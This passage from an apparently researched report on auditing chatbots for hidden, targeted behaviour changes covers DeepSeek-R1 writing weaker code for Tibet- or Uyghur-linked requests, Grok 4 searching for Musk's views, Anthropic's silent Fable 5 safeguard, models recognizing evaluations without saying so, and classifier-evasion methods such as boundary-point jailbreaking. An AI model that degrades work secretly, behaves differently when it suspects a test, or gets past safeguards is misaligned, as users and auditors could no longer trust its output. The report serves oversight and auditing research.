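They also tried to imitate real users through the API by adding old conversations or a short description of a person to the prompt. The descriptions produced more varied recommendations than real accounts did, so matching the variety of real answers would take some calibration. Ten simulated users with chat histories also answered 514 exam questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user an answer that had not appeared in ten plain API runs. Some of that is noise, since another ten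 plain runs would also have produced some new answers.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and in ChatGPT, where they used temporary chats to keep memory from affecting the results. An AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It used each of 14 opening messages to start a 20-turn conversation with both models in both settings, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants graded every reply for behaviors such as flattery, encouraging a delusion or suggesting outside help.

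GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat product, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. OpenAI's documentation presents these API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models, but a safety tester who relied on them would have overestimated harmful behavior in the chat version of GPT-4o and underestimated it in that of GPT-5. One possible reason is that ChatGPT routes sensitive conversations to another model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers have no way to test this routing through the API at scale. Their sample was small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (correlation 0.41), but disagreement between graders would not easily explain a fortyfold difference.

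The largest comparison of APIs and chat interfaces is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Wang, Baumann and colleagues put identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. They used new accounts with memory off, opened a fresh browser session for each question, and sent the two copies within seconds of each other. All seven systems scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. On a test of whether a model takes the user's side in a moral dispute regardless of how the user tells the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat product.

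The rankings of the seven systems also differed between the API and the chat products. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it in the chat product. Across the benchmarks, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.52.

These gaps appeared in blank accounts with no sign of deliberate concealment, which makes a real targeted change harder to recognize. Even the largest slice in the earlier worked example, a tenth of all traffic, lowered the average by only 4 points, less than GPT-5.4 Thinking's existing 4.6-point gap. The chat products were also less consistent, so audits of the real product are noisier. Repeating a question changed whether the answer was right 5.2% of the time in the chat product, compared with 3.1% through the API.

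An outside auditor also has to work slowly. To avoid overloading the companies' services, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 requests in any three hours. At that rate, 10,000 requests would take more than eight days, and the 174 million needed for a change in a 0.03% slice to show up in the average would take about 400 years.

### DeepSeek-R1 and code for disfavored groups

An auditor who suspects a particular activation condition needs far fewer requests. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), for example, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, writes worse code for people the Chinese government dislikes.

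The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas where mistakes create security holes, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. In most runs, they added a few words about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These words were irrelevant to the task, so they shouldn't have affected the code's security. Each model they tested did every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model rated the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated, it was 91% accurate at recognizing vulnerable code.

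When coding requests included no extra context, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was requested for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a 43% relative increase. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it.

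The Tibet figure would be weak evidence by itself. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the increase amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable ones. If the words had no effect, a simple test gives roughly a 3% chance of a gap that large, and with 120 versions compared with the baseline, a few such gaps would occur by chance. But chance gaps would be scattered among all the versions, including those about retailers and carmakers, rather than concentrated in those about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The refusal rate is also much too high to be due to chance.

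In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. Every site it built when they repeated the request had severe security holes. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. Neither a customer's trial of the Uyghur site nor an ordinary coding benchmark would have revealed the problem, because the site appeared to work and such benchmarks almost never mention Uyghurs.

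CrowdStrike ran the raw model without DeepSeek's app or API, so the differences came from the weights and not from a filter or rule in DeepSeek's software. The model's written reasoning also supports this. In some of the refusals, the reasoning included a note that Falun Gong was a sensitive group, a decision to concentrate on the technical request, and a detailed plan, but the model then replied only that it couldn't help. Because the test bypassed DeepSeek's app, it doesn't show what the app's users would have received.

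CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage code for certain groups. In its view, the company more likely trained the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, as Chinese rules on AI services require, and the model came to associate these names with bad things in general. Researchers call this kind of spillover, in which narrow training produces bad behavior in areas the training didn't cover, emergent misalignment. Uneven training data could also contribute, if the model had seen fewer good programs connected with Tibet than with the United States.

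The experiment can't distinguish between the last two explanations, because nearly all the places and groups on CrowdStrike's list are either American or politically sensitive in China. Adding a small country that isn't politically sensitive there, such as Bhutan, would have helped. If code for Bhutan were as insecure as code for Tibet, uneven data would be the better explanation.

The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, covers an earlier CrowdStrike experiment on the same question. It classes the experiment as an incident because insecure code can cause harm indirectly, which is true whichever explanation is right.

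### Checking which model a provider serves

Many companies sell access to models that others developed, and some may save money by serving a cheaper version than they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider may do this intentionally or unintentionally. The customer receives only text, and a single answer seldom shows which model wrote it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor collects one set of answers from the provider and another from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts. She then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. Let S(A, B) be the average count when one answer comes from A and the other from B. With P for the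 trusted copy and Q for the provider, the test statistic is

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. If the provider serves something else, the similarity between the sets drops and D rises. To learn how large D can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly computes it for two sets from the trusted copy.

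In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (one model offered by one provider) from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company learned of the study only when it came out.

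A provider can fail the test without committing fraud, for example by compressing the weights to save memory, adding a watermark or making a mistake in the code that picks each word. Some differences were large, though. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from the original model's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

The results depended on the prompts. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on general instructions but failed on programming problems, while Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B passed on programming problems but failed on general instructions. Both passed when asked to continue Wikipedia articles, so a test using only those prompts would have missed both failures.

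The test can't detect a targeted change that none of the tester's prompts trigger. D averages over those prompts, so its true value is then exactly zero, and more samples won't help. Careless changes to the weights are easier to catch. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a little extra training on code, and the test could detect the change from Wikipedia prompts with better than 50% power, because the training had slightly altered everything the model wrote. The test would probably do much worse against Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models, because their training penalized any change in ordinary conversations.

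A provider can also replace the model for only some requests. If it does so at random for a share ρ of them, D falls to ρ² times its value for full replacement, or 1% of that value when ρ is 10%. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative, the rank-based uniformity test, which typically compares each of the provider's answers with 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the provider is honest, its answer should be equally likely to rank anywhere among them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried versions of both tests on 200 short answers, a tenth of them from a substitute model. With alarm thresholds set high enough to clear honest providers with unusual settings, neither test ever detected the substitution.

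Their own method looks for individual answers that don't fit the advertised model. It runs that model locally and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers is under it. Honest providers differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, but these settings tend to shift all the answers together. The method estimates and removes this shift, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The table shows how often the method detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with 200 requests under the providers' default settings.

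| Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller relative) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, outside provider) | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, developer's platform) | 0% | 0% | 7% |

False alarms stayed below 7% for all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. This is a large improvement, and it shows that examining answers individually can partly avoid the dilution that defeats averages. But the method still needs between six and nine odd answers out of 200 to raise an alarm, depending on the model and settings. If 0.03% of answers were affected, one would appear in every 16 or 17 such audits on average. The simulated providers also chose at random which requests to replace, while a real provider could avoid replacing requests from new accounts or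 from accounts that send the varied questions auditors tend to ask.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. They relied mainly on a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models to find the closest match. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed to match the advertised model. For two of the three endpoints sold as GPT-5, the closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

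All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint and passed model equality testing on a set of competition mathematics problems. Yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's official version. A hospital that checked its supplier with the fingerprint test would have missed this difference. The three scores were so close together that a common cause seems likely, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish one from the answers.

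All these methods require a trusted version of the model to compare against. Auditors can download the weights of an open model, and they can compare a reseller's model with the official API. Outsiders have no such reference for ChatGPT itself. They can compare its current answers with earlier ones or compare answers between accounts, but a comparison with earlier answers won't reveal a hidden rule that has been there from the beginning.

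### From a difference to its cause

Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to find out why the chat products scored lower than the API versions. For five of the seven systems, they added to the API requests texts that had circulated online as the products' system prompts. This made the answers almost as inconsistent as in the chat products, but the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing how randomly the models chose their words made no significant difference in any of eight trials, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight. Other possible causes include routing, filters and different weights behind the same model name, but an outsider can't switch these off to test their effects.

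Comparing results from different dates can also help auditors detect a change, but its cause can be just as hard to identify. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with the SpiralBench project's August results from the same openings. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the endpoint's name hadn't changed. OpenAI might have updated the weights or the instructions, and small differences between the two test set-ups may also have contributed.

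CrowdStrike got further because it had the weights. It could rule out all of DeepSeek's software as the cause and read the model's reasoning. This traced the behavior to the model, but CrowdStrike could offer only a plausible explanation for why it occurred. Zhang and colleagues are similarly careful. They call an endpoint's label deceptive if the fingerprint points to another model, but add that this doesn't establish what the operator intended, since a reseller may have been deceived by its own supplier.

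Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to give researchers anonymized or synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalization works. This would make realistic tests much cheaper and help explain accidental differences like the one in the Princeton audit. It would help less against a deliberate targeted change, because a company could leave a secret rule out of its explanation.

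## Documented cases of deliberate targeted changes

An outside audit can show that a model's answers differ without showing whether anyone intended the difference. In a few cases the cause is also known, because a company explained it or because insiders or investigators exposed it. Most of the AI cases concern a subject, such as an election or a public figure. Uber provides the best record of a rule that singles out particular accounts, and Volkswagen provides the best record of one that detects a test and produces good behavior only until the test ends.

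### Two edits to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of the social network X read the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users view the prompt, so they could find the line without testing the model. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

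The rule was in the shared prompt, but whether it applied depended on the subject of the question. It affected the answer indirectly, by changing which sources Grok used. Someone who asked who spreads misinformation on X could have received a fluent reply with no sign that Grok had skipped the sources naming Musk or Trump. Babuschkin said the episode showed the system working as it should. That is a fair description of the prompt's openness, but one employee had still been able to change a major product's instructions alone.

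Three months later, on May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made another unauthorized change, this time to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed the company's review process. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about other things. For example, a user who asked why business software is hard to replace might get a message about attacks on farmers. Users noticed quickly, and xAI published its explanation the next day without naming the person or giving the wording of the change.

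If the instruction was supposed to apply only when people asked about South Africa, the model applied it far too broadly. Written instructions are prone to this, as Szablewski and colleagues found with their instructed models. An instruction that changed only answers about South Africa would have affected far fewer people, who would have had less reason to find the answers strange.

Grok's reply to one user was also that a rogue employee had altered its prompt, and its reply to a Rolling Stone writer was that the employee was probably not Musk. Neither reply is evidence of what happened, because a language model has no record of who edited its instructions. Grok could only repeat what people were already posting or make something up.

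xAI promised to add checks on prompt changes, to set up a monitoring team working around the clock, and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and which keeps a dated record of every edit. Publication would probably have exposed both changes within hours, provided that the published prompt was the one in use. It would not reveal code that adds a sentence for some accounts only.

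### Grok 4 and a behavior with no instruction behind it

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 had begun looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The published prompt did not explain this behavior. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a user asking for a one-word answer on whom Grok 4 supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Gaza" and "Hamas", then cited his position in its displayed reasoning. It ran similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

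Grok 4's system prompt had no instruction to do this, and instructed it to find sources representing all parties on contentious subjects. When the question was worded "Who should one" support instead of "Who do you" support, Grok 4 gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources. This informal paired test suggested that requests for the model's own opinion on a controversial subject triggered the behavior.

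xAI's explanation fits that result. The company said that when someone asked what Grok thought, the model inferred that its view should match xAI's or Musk's and went looking for it. xAI first added a note to the prompt that this was not the desired policy, and said that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. By July 15 it had also added an instruction that responses must come from independent analysis.

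The explanation is plausible, and the prompt worked against the behavior. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, and someone who wanted Grok to follow Musk's views could have trained it to do so without mentioning this in the prompt. Users also found the behavior easily only because Grok displayed its searches. If it had searched Musk's posts without showing it, they would have seen only some opinions that resembled his, which is much weaker evidence.

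### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch post described classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the post said users would be told whenever this happened.

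Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities, described a fourth safeguard that the launch post left out. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train the largest language models or designing the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and users would get no notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original passage from section 1.5, including the estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which is too little to show up in any published average.

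Anthropic said it was worried that Claude would speed up other developers who built equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction also affects people who would ignore the ban.

Anthropic had described this targeted change itself, so nobody had to detect it. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage describing it, and the software developer Willison (2026) shared it with his readers the day after the release in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic, as well as open-source researchers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* dates the reversal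 to late on Wednesday, June 10, about a day and a half after the launch. Starting that week, flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8, so the silent version ran for a few days at most.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now has a changelog, whose June 11 entry lists the edits. According to the rewritten section 1.5, Anthropic's apps show the user which model handled a flagged request, while the programming interface by default blocks the request and returns a reason. The section no longer includes the 0.03% estimate and gives no new figure, so outsiders can't compare the reach of the silent safeguard with that of the visible one. The current card mentions that an earlier version existed but doesn't include its original description.

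One section still discusses the earlier version, because Anthropic wanted to keep a record of its possible effects on the model's welfare. It says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which looked like distress. Anthropic then monitored for signs of distress and found no increase in the version it launched. A clumsy way of weakening a model can produce odd behavior that a user might notice, but a developer who tests for such behavior can remove it before release.

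The visible safeguards, by contrast, have a measurable effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of programming tasks in a command-line environment. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and in 20.9% of its trials a safeguard switched the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If the switching explains the whole difference, the dilution formula gives a fall of about 18 points within the affected trials. This calculation is possible because Anthropic published the share of trials affected and the unrestricted model's score, whereas users of the silent safeguard had neither figure for their own work.

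### Arguments for and against keeping a safeguard secret

Anthropic apologized and explained why it had made the safeguard invisible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

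The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* that evaders can learn from each notice that a request has set off the classifier, then reword it until the notice stops appearing. The company then has to widen the classifier to catch the rewordings, which also catches more innocent requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute, called boundary-point jailbreaking, that found general ways past Anthropic's classifiers by using whether each attempt was flagged to improve the next one.

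An evader who isn't told about the safeguard loses that easy signal but can still measure the quality of the answers. Anthropic never said how much the safeguard lowered that quality. If the drop was as large as in the earlier worked example, someone whose requests all fell in the slice could have detected it with a few dozen graded attempts. A large company could easily do this once, but an automated search would have to do it for each of thousands of rewordings, which takes far more work, especially if each attempt is a long engineering task. Silence would therefore have slowed automated evasion considerably, but a patient competitor would probably have detected the safeguard before long.

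One commenter on the *Thoughts* post expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours and treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another replied that developers who had never seen the model's full ability at AI research would find it hard to recognize the weakened version. That is true for the first few tests, but a competitor could still look for weakening by comparing the model's answers to differently worded versions of the same task.

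The main argument against silent filters is that they hide false positives. When a visible filter makes a mistake, users complain and the company can correct it. Understanding AI reported that on June 10, the question "What is protein?" triggered one of Fable 5's other, visible filters and caused a switch to Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. With a silent filter, the user would have got a slightly worse explanation of protein and would not have known to report it.

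After the reversal, Fable 5 similarly switched a reader of the *Thoughts* post to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the quality of the work was high and that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. His case supports Anthropic's warning that the visible version would catch more harmless work. It also shows that a person doing legitimate research could easily have missed a silent change.

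Another objection is that Anthropic could have extended the silent restriction to nearby subjects without users being able to tell. They might have noticed the model getting worse at some things, but they couldn't have distinguished a wider restriction from an ordinary decline. The boundary was already vague. Much AI safety research involves training models, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the safety researchers consulted could tell whether their own work would count as frontier development, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. This evidence comes from one day of conversations with friends, but it suggests that the safeguard affected trust well beyond the organizations it was meant to affect.

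Mowshowitz argues that a silent safeguard might affect 0.03% of requests, but if people worry about it in 3% of their requests, it does more harm than a visible switch affecting 0.3%. The 3% and 0.3% figures are illustrative, and his conclusion depends on how much harm a worry does compared with a weaker answer. But users could stop worrying only by checking, and Anthropic had given them no way to do so.

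He also points out that every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways users can't see, so the critics were objecting to a matter of degree. This is partly right, since training a model to avoid violent stories also makes it worse at something without users being told. However, such training usually affects all users, and a tester can observe the result by asking for a violent story. The Fable 5 safeguard affected only a small fraction of use, and the model still appeared to be trying its best.

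*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards for cybersecurity, where the danger is more immediate, if they work so well against evaders. It doesn't answer the question. One possible reason is that false reassurance does more damage in cybersecurity. A hospital that asks a secretly weakened model to look for vulnerabilities in its software may conclude that there are none. If the hospital saw a notice, it would know to ask someone else.

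The reversal made the restriction visible but left it in place. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. That objection applies equally to the visible restriction, though users now get the kind of notice that Forethought has asked companies to pledge.

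### Conflicting answers on America.gov

On September 29, 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and helps people find government information and services. On the first day it told users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won himself. *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) reported that same afternoon that the chatbot had stopped answering the question. Outsiders never learned whether there was a rule behind the change, unlike with Fable 5, where they knew the rule but couldn't tell when it applied.

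The next day's answers were inconsistent. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) describes asking at about 9:15 a.m. on September 30 who won the 2020 election and getting a refusal to provide "political commentary, including election results". An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in northwest Arkansas was told that Biden had won. In Jacksonville, Florida, the answer depended on how the question was phrased. By late afternoon, when the article came out, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the first day.

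A conditional rule that staff introduced gradually or later removed could produce this pattern, but so could several innocent causes. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at a federal agency, told Lotz that such questions may fall near the model's threshold for refusing political questions, so that whether it answers is partly chance. Gemini and Grok may also respond to the question differently. According to America.gov, the site may store some answers and reuse them for up to two hours, so two people could get different replies if one of them receives a stored answer.

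Chance alone can easily give a few people different results. If the chatbot refused at random half the time, three people asking independently would get mixed results three times out of four. Reuse of saved refusals is a weaker explanation by itself. A refusal saved on Tuesday afternoon should have expired long before Wednesday morning, so the system must have kept producing new ones. Neither point shows whether anyone had told the chatbot to refuse.

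The chatbot did not refuse every topic that was awkward for the president. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), on September 30 it declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever. This pattern is consistent with either an instruction about past elections or a model that treats elections as more political than price statistics.

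News organizations disagreed about whether the evidence showed that the White House had changed the chatbot. The headline of *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) says that the White House made the chatbot stop answering. A report by the news agency AFP, carried in The Straits Times, said it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Lotz asked the General Services Administration, a federal agency, about the chatbot's guardrails, but it did not immediately respond. The chatbot refused to share its instructions.

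The testers could have learned whether the refusal rate really differed by place or changed over time by asking their questions many times from several places at the same hour, with the wording varied enough to avoid stored answers. But even a clear change over time could come from a new instruction, a different mix of the two models or an update by one of their developers. Finding out which would require the site's records.

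### Greyball and the Volkswagen defeat device

None of these AI cases involves a rule for chosen individuals, but the ride-hailing company Uber used one for years. In *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017), Mike Isaac of The New York Times described Greyball, a program Uber used from 2014 to avoid officials in cities where its service was illegal or in dispute. Inspectors would try to order a ride so they could fine the driver. Uber's staff looked for accounts that might belong to inspectors and tagged those accounts in the company's software.

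Uber employees used several clues to identify government officials running sting operations against its drivers. They drew a digital boundary around government offices and looked for people who repeatedly opened the app nearby. They also checked whether a user's payment card was linked to a police credit union. Because officials often bought cheap phones for the stings, employees went to local shops to look up the identifying numbers of the cheapest models. Officials whose accounts had been tagged saw a map with imaginary cars or no cars at all. If a real driver accepted a tagged official's request, the ride could be canceled.

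Uber's Greyball was a feature flag applied to hand-picked accounts. An investigation by the city of Portland, Oregon, later found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts there, 16 of them belonging to government officials. Uber's average waiting times and number of completed rides in Portland would have been practically the same without it. A Portland inspector tried to order rides in 2014 and failed, but canceled rides are common, and he had no way to know that a neighbor's app showed different cars. Greyball became public after about three years, when four current and former employees talked to New York Times reporter Mike Isaac.

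Uber at first defended Greyball as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service, including competitors and people who meant to harm drivers, and it had in fact used the tool for such purposes. Within a week of the article, Uber said it would prohibit using Greyball against regulators. Greyball is a concrete example of the kind of reuse that Forethought worries about in chatbots.

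Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the wheels turning on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software detected a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

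Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their nitrogen oxide emissions properly only under laboratory test conditions. The excess emissions occurred in normal driving, which was nearly all of the cars' use, so no number of additional laboratory tests would have found them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, covered three diesel cars. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, though both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road.

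This was a paired test, and the third car made it harder to blame the roads or the equipment, but the results still didn't establish intent. For more than a year, Volkswagen attributed them to technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators found that the repair had done little and refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. *How They Did It* (2017), an analysis of the engine software by Contag and colleagues, later found the code, which compared the distance a car had covered over time with curves that matched the official test cycles.

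A chatbot provider could recognize tests more easily than Volkswagen did, since benchmark questions are public and access keys identify testers. Models can also recognize tests without a programmed rule. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model was aware of being evaluated at significant rates and didn't always say so. A behavior trained into the weights could therefore activate only when the model thinks it isn't being tested, though this finding doesn't show that the model behaves worse in that case.

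### Why these cases became public

No statistical audit uncovered any of the AI changes. The table lists how people discovered each confirmed behavior and what would probably have kept it hidden.

| Case | How long it lasted | How people found out | What would probably have hidden it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Briefly | Users read the system prompt | Code that added the line only for some accounts |
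| Grok, May 2025 | Less than two days | Replies about South Africa under unrelated posts | A condition that kept to its subject |
| Grok 4, July 2025 (unintended, according to xAI) | At least several days | Grok displayed its searches | Hidden searches and reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A few days | Anthropic described it in the system card | Leaving out one paragraph |
| Greyball | About three years | Employees talked to a reporter | Fewer people who knew |
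| Volkswagen | About seven years | Researchers tested cars on the road | Testing only in the laboratory |

All of the AI behaviors lasted days, while the other two lasted years. People notice conspicuous changes quickly, so a list of known cases will contain many short ones, and it will omit any change that nobody has noticed yet, however long it has been running. These cases therefore don't show that hidden rules in chatbots are short-lived.

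For the same reason, the absence of a known case resembling Greyball in a chatbot is weak evidence that there has been none. Suppose companies had made 50 such changes, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would know of none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, compared with 100% if companies had made no such changes. The absence of known cases is therefore less than twice as likely with no changes as with 50. It would be much stronger evidence if each change had a 10% chance of becoming public, because all 50 would then stay secret only about 0.5% of the time.

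How often such changes leak probably depends on how many people know about them. Isaac reported that at least 50 people inside Uber knew about Greyball, yet it lasted for years. Engineers had to write Volkswagen's software and adapt it to new car models. By Babuschkin's account, one employee made the February change to Grok without asking anyone. If that employee had been able to put the line where users couldn't read it, there might have been no one else to report it.

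## Sampling designs that could catch a narrow change

If nobody inside a company reports a hidden rule, someone has to find it by testing. When the change is narrow, which accounts testers use usually matters more than how many questions they ask.

### Choosing accounts before requests

An auditor can draw requests at random from all traffic, or she can draw accounts first and then send a few requests from each. Drawing accounts first suits a change aimed at particular users. Suppose a share π of accounts is affected, and a share q of the auditor's requests from an affected account gets a changed answer. If she sends m requests from each of k accounts, the chance of at least one changed answer is

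1 − [1 − π × (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)]ᵏ

The table applies this to a budget of 2,000 requests, with π = 1.5% and q = 10%.

| Accounts | Requests from each | Chance of at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 26% |
| 200 | 10 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 95% |

Recruiting an account usually costs far more than sending a request, so 200 accounts with ten requests each is probably the best of the three.

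The real share may be much smaller than 1.5%. If a change affects 300 of a chatbot's 100 million accounts, an auditor needs about a million random accounts for a 95% chance of including one. She can greatly reduce that number by oversampling the accounts where a hidden change would be most tempting or most harmful, such as those of officials, journalists and hospital staff. If all 300 are among 20,000 such accounts, a random sample of 200 gives the same 95% chance. To estimate the overall rate afterwards, she weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for measuring very rare failures in OpenAI's own tests. Oversampling fails if the auditor guesses wrong about who the targets are.

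### Paired tests and how often to repeat them

In a paired test of a user's profile, the auditor changes one attribute and sends the same request several times under each version, in mixed order. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) changed only the stored user name and used several responses to each prompt. The repeats show how much responses vary by chance, as they did in the Princeton audit. A swap that shouldn't matter is a useful control, as when Lamerton and Roger's audits substituted four other politicians.

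Two repeats per version are too few to judge a single question. Four answers can be divided into two pairs in six ways, so one time in six, chance alone would make both answers for one version score higher than both for the other. With five answers per version, the figure is one in 252. The number of repeats needed also depends on the size of the effect. A fall in the success rate from 80% to 40% takes about 20 answers per version to detect, but a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290.

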